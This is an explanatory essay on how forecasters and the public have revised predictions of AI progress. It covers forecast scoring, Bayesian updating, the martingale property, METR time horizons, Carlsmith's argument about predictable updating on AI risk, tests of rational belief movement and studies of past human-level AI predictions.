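# How Well Experts and the Public Have Updated Their Forecasts of AI Progress

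## Forecasts, calibration and updating: the basic ideas

For about twenty years, researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and the public have forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) with dates and probabilities, and have changed their forecasts as results came in. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a typical case. In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI, forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By the end of 2025 the best score was already 40%, and Todd had corrected the method behind the forecast. The best score reached 94% by September 2026.

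Such a case raises three separate questions. The first is whether the forecast was accurate, and it was not, since 32 is far from 94. The second is whether Todd's confidence was justified, which depends on the range around the 32, because a wide range expresses less confidence than a narrow one. The third is whether Todd revised by the right amount, which depends on what a forecaster could have known in December 2025 and cannot be determined from the September 2026 score. A forecaster can be accurate by luck without having good reason to be confident, or can respond correctly to all the evidence and still be wrong because the evidence was misleading.

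### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a statement that will turn out true or false, such as 0.7 for "an AI system will score above 90% on this test by 31 December". The statement needs a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Deciding this from the actual outcome is called resolution.

Writing a rule for deciding whether a forecast came true is harder than it looks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Nobody can clearly judge whether AGI has arrived, so forecasting websites substitute a narrower target that can be checked. Narrower targets are easier to reach, and for that reason alone the websites' dates are probably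 too early for AGI.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration alone is not skill: someone who answers 50% to every question, in a set where half the events happen, is perfectly calibrated and no use to anybody. The Brier score takes in both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster answers five questions about next year's AI systems:

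| Question | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap if the forecaster had claimed certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.192 | 0.40 |

Answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better than that. The last column shows a bolder forecaster who leans the same way on each question but rounds every answer to 0 or 1. Both lean the right way on three questions out of five, but the bolder one scores much worse than someone who always answers 0.5.

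Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q, and both exaggerating and hedging make it worse.

A tally of hits and misses leaves out how likely the forecaster thought each prediction was. The State of AI Report, an annual investor-run review, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is unusually open, but readers can't judge the 48% hit rate from it, because that rate would be excellent for long shots and very poor for near-certainties.

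One missed forecast is weak evidence about calibration, because even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes miss. If they make ten independent forecasts at 90%, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the chance of three or more is about 7%. It takes dozens of resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time or only 80%. Questions about AI are also rarely independent, because a year of fast progress pushes up mathematics scores, coding scores and company revenue together. Todd counts three outcomes inside the stated ranges and two outside, and in both misses the forecast was much too slow. Those two misses may come from a single mistaken assumption about the pace of progress.

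Researchers identify superforecasters by their long records of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics. It is unclear how far that skill carries over to AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know the subject but have no particular training in forecasting, that the reverse is true of superforecasters, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting one group against the other. No one can yet score either group on AGI itself, because no forecast of its arrival has resolved.

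### Updating by the right amount

Updating means changing a stated probability or date in response to new evidence. The standard for how much to change it is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

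The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a speed-up in AI progress since 2024 would continue or fade. A forecaster might then have given 20% to "progress follows the fast trend" and 80% to "progress returns to the slow one". If a benchmark result came in that was three times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one, the odds on the fast trend would triple from 0.25 to 0.75, and its probability would rise to 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 imagined worlds, 20 fast and 80 slow, the result might appear in 60% of the fast worlds and 20% of the slow ones. It would then appear in 12 fast worlds and 16 slow ones, and 12 out of 28 is about 43%.

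A forecaster who moves only from 20% to 25% has under-reacted, as if the result were 1.3 times as likely under the fast trend when it was three times as likely. One who jumps to 80% has over-reacted, because that would be right only if the result were 16 times as likely. Both are mistakes however things turn out. If the fast trend proves real, the forecaster at 80% will have the better Brier score on that question but will still have revised too much. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule also cannot expect their own probability to rise or fall on average, a constraint called the martingale property.

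Estimating the likelihood ratio is harder than multiplying by it, because it requires two estimates and people tend to make only one. They notice how well a striking result fits the fast trend but forget to ask how often the slow trend would have produced it anyway. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on software engineering (SWE), gives a good example of taking that second question into account. Two new models had clearly beaten the writer's expectations, but the writer updated only a little because some models are bound to be large jumps. When the next release also beat the writer's expectations, which had already risen, the writer updated further. In the worked example, a second result with a likelihood ratio of 3 would take the odds from 0.75 to 2.25 and the probability to 69%. This assumes that the second result is independent evidence, and it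 should count for less if the same lucky training method improved both models.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Sarma and colleagues describe how this happened to MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, the model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and since then leading models have scored so close together near the top that the test hardly distinguishes them. Scores are also hard to extrapolate. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Projecting early scores forward in a straight line will therefore underestimate progress.

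At METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure meant to last longer. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks against the clock, the AI system attempts each task several times, and the researchers fit a curve for the chance of success against human time. In its simplest form the curve is

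P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success falls off. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. With b = 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. It doesn't mean that the system works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time. The tasks are well-defined, self-contained pieces of software, machine-learning and security work, and the human times are closer to those of a newcomer than to those of somebody who knows the project. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore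 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Horizons have moved forecasts in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back in August 2025 at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for the newly released GPT-5. When a hypothesis makes a result likely and the result doesn't appear, that is evidence against the hypothesis. With a likelihood ratio of one third, the 20% in the worked example would fall to about 8%. METR (2026) later enlarged its set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

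Cotra (2026), by contrast, revised a forecast upward in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February a new model's horizon was measured at around 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

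Taken alone, the 12-hour estimate deserved only a modest likelihood ratio in favor of the fast trend, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the slow trend could easily have produced it. Cotra relied more on the raw results, in which the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and on agents elsewhere finishing tightly specified projects that would take a person weeks. Starting from 12 hours, ten more months of growth gives 33 hours at the historical doubling time of about 210 days (Greenblatt's figure) and about 128 hours at a doubling time of 89 days. Forecasting more than 100 hours therefore meant committing almost fully to the fast trend.

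*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is at the upper edge of the January range and well below the March guess, so the revision would have been too large. But Faisal gives no success rate, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In March, Cotra had doubted that METR would be able to measure horizons through to December.

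### Timelines and median dates

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI capability will arrive. In its full form it is a probability for every year, usually stated cumulatively, as the chance that the event has happened by then. The median date is the year by which that chance reaches 50%. Here are two invented forecasters with the same median:

| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
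|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 35% |
| 2035 | 25% | 45% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 80% | 55% |
| 2100 | 99% | 70% |

A headline would report both forecasts as "2040", but B thinks the event is seven times as likely to happen by 2030 as A does, and leaves a 30% chance that it happens after 2100 or never. They would also update differently if 2030 ended without the event and they had learned nothing else. Each would remove the probability assigned to the years that had passed and rescale the rest to total 100%. A's median would move to 2041, and B's to the early 2090s. Moving a forecast later can therefore be a correct response to an uneventful year, and how far it should move depends on how the probability is spread, which the median doesn't show.

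The mode, or single most likely year, is usually earlier than the median, because an event can be delayed by much longer than it can be brought forward. Todd notes that *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, follows the course of events its authors considered most likely, not their median forecast.

A forecast needs to define the event as carefully as the date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in widespread products, and when it has measurable effects on the economy. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may not disagree.

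### A short chronology

In 2006, attendees at a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI answered a poll on when machines would match human intelligence. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2020 a model Cotra based on estimates of the brain's computing capacity put transformative AI at around 2050, while the median forecast for AGI on the public website Metaculus was about 2070. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, moved from 2060 to 2047. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and by early 2026 the Metaculus median was about 2033. In September 2026, by Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems. In November 2026, Lifland,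 Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Earlier that year, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

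## How to test whether a change of belief was rational

Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus median date for AGI came forward by almost forty years. Under Bayes' rule, the right size for such a revision depends on a likelihood ratio, which forecasters rarely publish. Economists have therefore looked for tests that need only the probabilities a person stated over time. Most of these start from the martingale property.

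### The martingale property

A rational forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, with each weighted by its chance of coming about. Another name for this is conservation of expected evidence. The proof is short. Suppose a forecaster gives statement A a probability p and is about to see evidence that can come out in several ways, e₁, e₂ and so on. After seeing eᵢ they will hold the probability P(A | eᵢ). The average of these later probabilities is

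Σ P(eᵢ) · P(A | eᵢ) = Σ P(A and eᵢ) = P(A) = p

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the eᵢ must happen, so the probabilities of A happening together with each eᵢ add up to the probability of A. This is a special case of the law of total expectation.

The benchmark example from the previous section satisfies the rule. The striking result appeared in 28 of the 100 imagined worlds and raised the probability of the fast trend from 20% to 43%. Of the 72 worlds where it didn't appear, 8 were fast, so its absence lowered the probability to 11%. Weighting 43% by 0.28 and 11% by 0.72 and adding the results gives the original 20%.

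A person who expects to believe something later should believe it now. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance, but expects to give it 30% on average after seeing next year's AI models, already has grounds for 30%.

The rule also limits how likely a forecaster can think a large increase is. Suppose a forecaster at p thinks there is a chance c that their probability will at some point reach x times p. If they stopped updating when it did, their average final probability would be at least c · xp. That average has to equal p, so c can't be more than 1/x. A forecaster at 1% should therefore give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%.

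### Carlsmith's argument about AI risk

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this reasoning to a pattern that follows major model releases. People try the new system, find it better than the last one, and become much more worried that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) will cause an existential catastrophe. Their increased worry makes sense if the progress surprised them, but much less sense if they expected it.

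Carlsmith's main example is GPT-6, which was still a future model in 2023. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. To be consistent, they should put the chance of catastrophe today at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But if they imagine the scary-smart model only vaguely, they may guess that they would put the chance at only 20% after seeing it, which makes today's estimate 18%. When the model arrives and is scary smart, their estimate rises to 50%.

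Someone else could make money from that gap. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. The forecaster expects to value it at $20 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, so they would agree in advance to sell it for $30 in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith thinks this happens because people can accept a prediction intellectually without feeling that it is real. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI agents living in a small simulated town, and felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would see such a paper.

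Carlsmith's own forecast of AI risk had the same fault. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. He also thought it 65% likely that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be built by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. He realised that he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk warranted when he faced them, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. Under the 1/x limit, he should have considered a rise that large less than 50% likely.

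The limit is stricter for people with very low numbers. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in five million, looks at GPT-6 and starts to feel that 1% is about right. If the model's abilities caused this 50,000-fold increase, the sceptic should have given less than one chance in 50,000 to a model that good. A person who already expected such a model can't defend both numbers. The limit also applies to people who are almost certain of doom. At 99.99%, they should give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

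The argument holds only if forecasters trust their later selves. A person with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they are on the plane, and shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because that self will have seen more. He accepts that this applies in both directions, so if he meets very advanced AI and feels calmer than he expected, that is also evidence.

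A broken limit shows that something went wrong, but not which number was at fault. Carlsmith advises someone whose old estimate was too low to say "oops" and take the better number, without lowering it to be consistent with the old one. Small probabilities are especially unreliable. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and a second later, with no new evidence, one in 10⁴⁰, because they never worked out a probability in the first place.

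It is also risky to jump to where a trend in one's own beliefs seems to lead. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* points out that the beliefs may already have overshot, in which case the jump would make the error larger.

### Steady revision in one direction

The martingale property requires only that a forecaster's expected revision be zero. People often take it to mean that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, but they sometimes can. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, expects with 99% confidence to become more certain. The small chance of a fall from 99% to zero balances the large chance of a one-point rise. Carlsmith credits discussions with Greg Lewis and Abram Demski on this point. Their argument depends on skew: when the possible revisions are small and likely in one direction but large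 and unlikely in the other, a rational forecaster will usually move in the likely direction.

Forecasts with a deadline show this most clearly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an event will happen within ten years, at a constant rate. The chance that a year passes without the event is then 0.5^(1/10), or about 93%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast should fall from 50% to 46% after one year, then to 43%, 38%, 34% and 29% over the next four. The last figure is 1 − 0.5^(5/10). Someone who saw five revisions in the same direction might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had been too slow to lower the forecast.

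But the forecaster had no reason to start at 29%. At the start, there was a 71% chance that five years would pass without the event, which would bring the forecast to 29%, and a 29% chance that the event would happen in that time, which would bring it to 100%. The weighted average is 0.71 × 29% + 0.29 × 100%, or about 50%.

Changes in a forecast can be skewed even when the question has no deadline. Someone who gives a claim an 80% probability expects most of the coming evidence to support it. They might have an 80% chance of rising to 85% and a 20% chance of falling to 60%, which averages to 80%. This source of skew disappears only near 50%.

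A forecaster can expect to become more confident in something they think is false. Carlsmith, borrowing from the researcher Katja Grace, imagines a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. Most likely there will be no sign, and the risk will rise to 10%. A person who thinks that AGI is likely and that it carries a small risk may be in the same position, growing more worried as AGI gets closer and relaxing only after it has arrived safely. But the missing sign raises the risk by only two percentage points, so a jump from 8% to 50% would need another explanation.

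A run of revisions in one direction is weak evidence of slow updating, because good forecasters also produce many such runs, though fewer than slow updaters do. The two are easier to tell apart over many questions, since a good forecaster's past revisions shouldn't help predict the average size of the next one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, as they would be if forecasters took in news too slowly. Skewed revisions, in which rare large jumps offset many small drifts, don't create such a correlation if the sample includes both. *Is Metaculus slow to update*, by contrast, found hardly any such correlation in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts on about 1,000 questions.

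Even a correlation like the one Nordhaus found doesn't prove irrationality. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) simulated forecasters who follow Bayes' rule perfectly but don't know the process that generates the data. After learning from data on American interest rates going back to the early 1950s, these forecasters made forecasts for 1981 to 2019 with the same faults as those of real professionals, including errors that persisted in one direction and revisions that predicted later errors. In a further simulation, where the researchers knew the true process, the forecasters' beliefs were still far from the truth after 70 years of data.

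Forecasters can learn very little about a long-run trend from quarterly changes, so their starting beliefs can affect their forecasts for decades. A Bayesian always expects their future belief to equal their current one on average, which is called the martingale property. Their actual record will fit this pattern on average only if their starting beliefs were right. The long-run pace of AI progress is probably just as hard to learn, so a few surprises in the same direction don't show that forecasters reasoned badly.

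### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test from the size of revisions. They measure belief movement by summing the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain.

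The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability goes from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The martingale property means that p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so expected movement from start to resolution equals the uncertainty at the start.

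The claim that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads starts at a probability of 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, and movement is 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

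Now suppose a forecaster gives an event 10%, then 30%, 20% and 60%, and then it happens. The movement is

0.2² + 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.37

The initial uncertainty was 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so the forecaster moved about four times as much as a rational person starting from 10% moves on average. This doesn't prove the forecaster was irrational, because the 0.09 is an average over cases in which the event mostly doesn't happen, and when it does happen a lot of movement is unavoidable. A forecaster who stayed at 10% until the event and then jumped to 100% would have moved 0.81. Over 100 such questions, ten of these jumps and ninety drops from 10% to zero add up to 9.0, or 0.09 per question.

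Since movement is never negative, the chance that it reaches k times its average is at most 1/k. This limit alone allows a rational forecaster to have movement of 0.37 or more up to 24% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin derive a tighter limit, under which movement on a single path starting at 10% would have to exceed 1.64 before one could reject rationality at the usual 5% level.

Movement on a single path is never suspiciously small. In the ten-year example, nothing happens half the time, and a forecaster who revises once a year then moves only about 0.026 in total, roughly a tenth of the expected 0.25.

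In practice, the test pools revisions from many questions and checks whether movement minus uncertainty reduction averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only if total movement is at least 3. A rational forecaster would need about 12 resolved questions with starting forecasts of 50% to produce that much movement, or about 34 with starting forecasts of 10%.

Even then, the test can easily miss a moderate error. In the paper's simulation, a forecaster received signals with a likelihood ratio of 3 but treated them as if the ratio were about 2.5. The test detected this under-reaction in 13% of samples with 10 questions, 25% of samples with 30, and 63% of samples with 100.

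Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to 3,408 volunteers who made almost 600,000 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. Random reporting errors could inflate movement, but to explain the whole excess they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%, which is hard to believe. Some people were also consistently more prone to excess movement. Among the more active forecasters, excess movement in the first half of a year strongly predicted excess movement in the second half. These volunteers changed their forecasts too much, whereas the forecasters Nordhaus studied changed theirs too slowly. Laboratory experiments also find both errors, so we can't safely assume that forecasters generally err in one direction.

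In the paper's simple models, too much movement indicates that people overreact to new evidence or forget old evidence, and too little indicates the opposite. This interpretation can be wrong for AI forecasts. Under the formula above, every rise from below 50% counts as excess movement. If sceptics of fast AI progress went from 10% to 20% and then 35%, the test would find too much movement, even if their real mistake was to start too low and respond too slowly.

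People who ignore the news can also pass the test. Someone who stays at 50% until the answer is known has a squared change of exactly 0.25, which is what the formula requires. The test can therefore detect people who misjudge benchmark results, but not people who never look at them.

Checking calibration can't replace the test either. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest signal. This person is perfectly calibrated, so when they say 75%, the event happens 75% of the time. But their probability never stops swinging back and forth, because they discard all earlier evidence.

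How often someone revises a forecast is not much of a guide either. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa calculated that a forecaster who starts at 50% and always moves by one point needs 2,500 revisions on average to reach certainty, or four or five a week over ten years. This is because each revision contributes only 0.0001 to the expected movement of 0.25. A reply to the post pointed out that with ten-point steps, the average would be only 25 revisions. If the danger were spread evenly over ten years and came without warning, the typical weekly change would be only about a tenth of a point.

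Repeated swings between the same two probabilities are more suspicious than a single swing. One reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational forecaster has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. The chance of ever rising from 20% to 30% is at most 2/3, and the chance of then falling back to 20% is at most 7/8. Their product, raised to the tenth power, is about 0.46%.

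### Why a median date can jump

All of this applies to probabilities. Much of the record on AI consists of median dates, and the martingale property doesn't hold for them.

Some people's AGI timelines have two peaks. A contributor to *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* expects that either ordinary progress in deep learning will be enough for AGI or a big roadblock will require a major scientific breakthrough. Suppose a forecaster with such a view expects AGI either between 2028 and 2032 or between 2055 and 2064, with each year within a period equally likely.

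| Probability of the early case | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2057 | 2049 |
| 45% | 2055 | 2046 |
| 55% | 2032 | 2043 |

Raising the probability of the earlier case from 45% to 55% brings the median forward by 23 years. This requires only weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A headline about the new median would suggest a complete change of mind, though the forecaster has shifted only ten percentage points of probability between the two cases.

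The median can also drift predictably. Suppose the forecaster is at 45% and expects evidence that is equally likely to take them to 35% or 55%. The average is still 45%, as it should be. But the median, now 2055, will become either 2057 or 2032, so on average it will move earlier by about eleven years. The forecaster knows this in advance and still has no reason to change the forecast today.

The effect is larger when the distribution has two separate peaks, but any flat stretch can produce it. Forecaster B in the previous section had a median of 2040, with 45% by 2035 and 55% by 2050. Adding five percentage points to all of B's probabilities moves the median to 2035, and subtracting five moves it to 2050. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for this kind of wide distribution. Forecasters who follow that advice should expect their medians to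 move a good deal.

The mean date does follow the martingale rule, but it has no finite value if the forecaster gives some probability to "never". Even where the mean exists, a series of means alone can't be tested for excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that any such series, however erratic, could be very likely for a rational person under some set of possible outcomes. To judge the movement, one also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was about the date at the start.

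### The data each test needs

| Test | Data it needs | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of present and expected beliefs (Carlsmith) | One person's probabilities for future evidence, and for the outcome given that evidence | Numbers that fit together but are all wrong |
| Correlation between successive revisions (Nordhaus) | A long series of forecasts of the same events by the same forecaster | Overreaction or underreaction that leaves revisions uncorrelated |
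| Movement against uncertainty (Augenblick and Rabin) | Repeated probabilities from the same people on the same questions, with total movement of at least 3 | Evidence that people ignored |
| Calibration | Dozens of resolved questions | Badly sized revisions along the way |

Economists have long had such data. Nordhaus and Durlauf's *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and the consensus over just five years. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) proposed pooling revisions across events when there are only a few forecasts of each.

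Most records of AI forecasts lack at least one of the parts needed for this test. The best-known surveys of AI researchers draw a new sample each time, so some of the 13-year shift in their median forecast date between 2022 and 2023 could have come from different people answering. Only a panel, which asks the same people the same question repeatedly, can rule that out.

People who publish their views over several years solve this problem, but they usually give only a median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the statements of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. His median for AGI was 2029 in early 2022, and 2027 from December 2022 until at least January 2025. A constant median over two eventful years could mean that the news matched his expectations, or that his probabilities changed a lot without moving the median.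 The medians alone don't show which happened, and one person's forecasts of one event would be too little data for the test anyway.

Long-range forecasts have not resolved yet, but the movement test can work without outcomes because the equality between movement and uncertainty reduction holds over any stretch of time. Without outcomes, however, the test can't detect people who update consistently but from false assumptions about the world.

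Market prices come in long, frequent series, but they are an imperfect substitute because a price reflects both what investors believe and how much they want protection against bad outcomes. Augenblick and Lazarus (2022) show in *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations* that the probabilities implied by option prices can therefore move more than the rule allows, even when investors are rational.

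Short-range questions about benchmarks, revenue or investment are the best material for this test, if forecasters give probabilities and revise them before the questions resolve. Many such questions now resolve every year, though their outcomes are rarely independent.

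## Predictions by individual researchers and company leaders

For most of the history of AI, forecasts were remarks in books, articles, talks and interviews. Hardly any came with a probability, so anyone testing them must first decide what each one meant and what would make it true.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to do this for the whole literature. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range and the 50% year if they gave a probability. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions for AI slightly below or above human level, because there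 were about as many of one kind as of the other.

Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years, even after excluding dates beyond 2100. Armstrong and Sotala had expected something like this, because research on expertise finds that people develop good judgement where they get quick feedback, and people predicting human-level AI get almost none.

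Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular suspicions about AI forecasters. One is that they always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to make their work sound important but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career. The data gave this some support, as 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The other suspicion, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of it. A simpler check in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also counts against the law. If people expected AI to arrive just before their own deaths, older predictors would expect a much shorter wait, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017.

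The predictions could cluster around twenty years without bad reasoning. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. In 1970 their median date is 1990, and if AI still hasn't arrived by then, their median date moves to 2010. But this forecaster has learned nothing from two decades of research about how close AI is, which is strange for an expert.

### The misread column

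Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. It found that 34% of expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, against 39% of non-expert ones. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The analysis had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how someone arrived at a date, not whether they were an expert (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). Experts who gave reasons could therefore be counted as non-experts, and non-experts who relied on expert opinion could be counted as experts. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

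Armstrong then regrouped the predictors by field, and the groups did differ. The last column below comes from AI Impacts, which cut the 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. AI Impacts also coded the predictions differently, using the first year by which a statement implied AI was more likely than not.

| Group | Predicting 10–25 years ahead | Predicting more than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
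|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining two for the last column. Still, an 18-year gap between two kinds of specialist is hard to reconcile with the claim that expertise made no difference. AGI researchers may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to take up AGI research. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that the second explanation works even if nobody is biased, because a field that attracts only the most optimistic people will be too optimistic on average. In 2012 that would have been a good reason to discount the AGI researchers' dates, but their median of 2033 matches the Metaculus median for AGI in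 early 2026.

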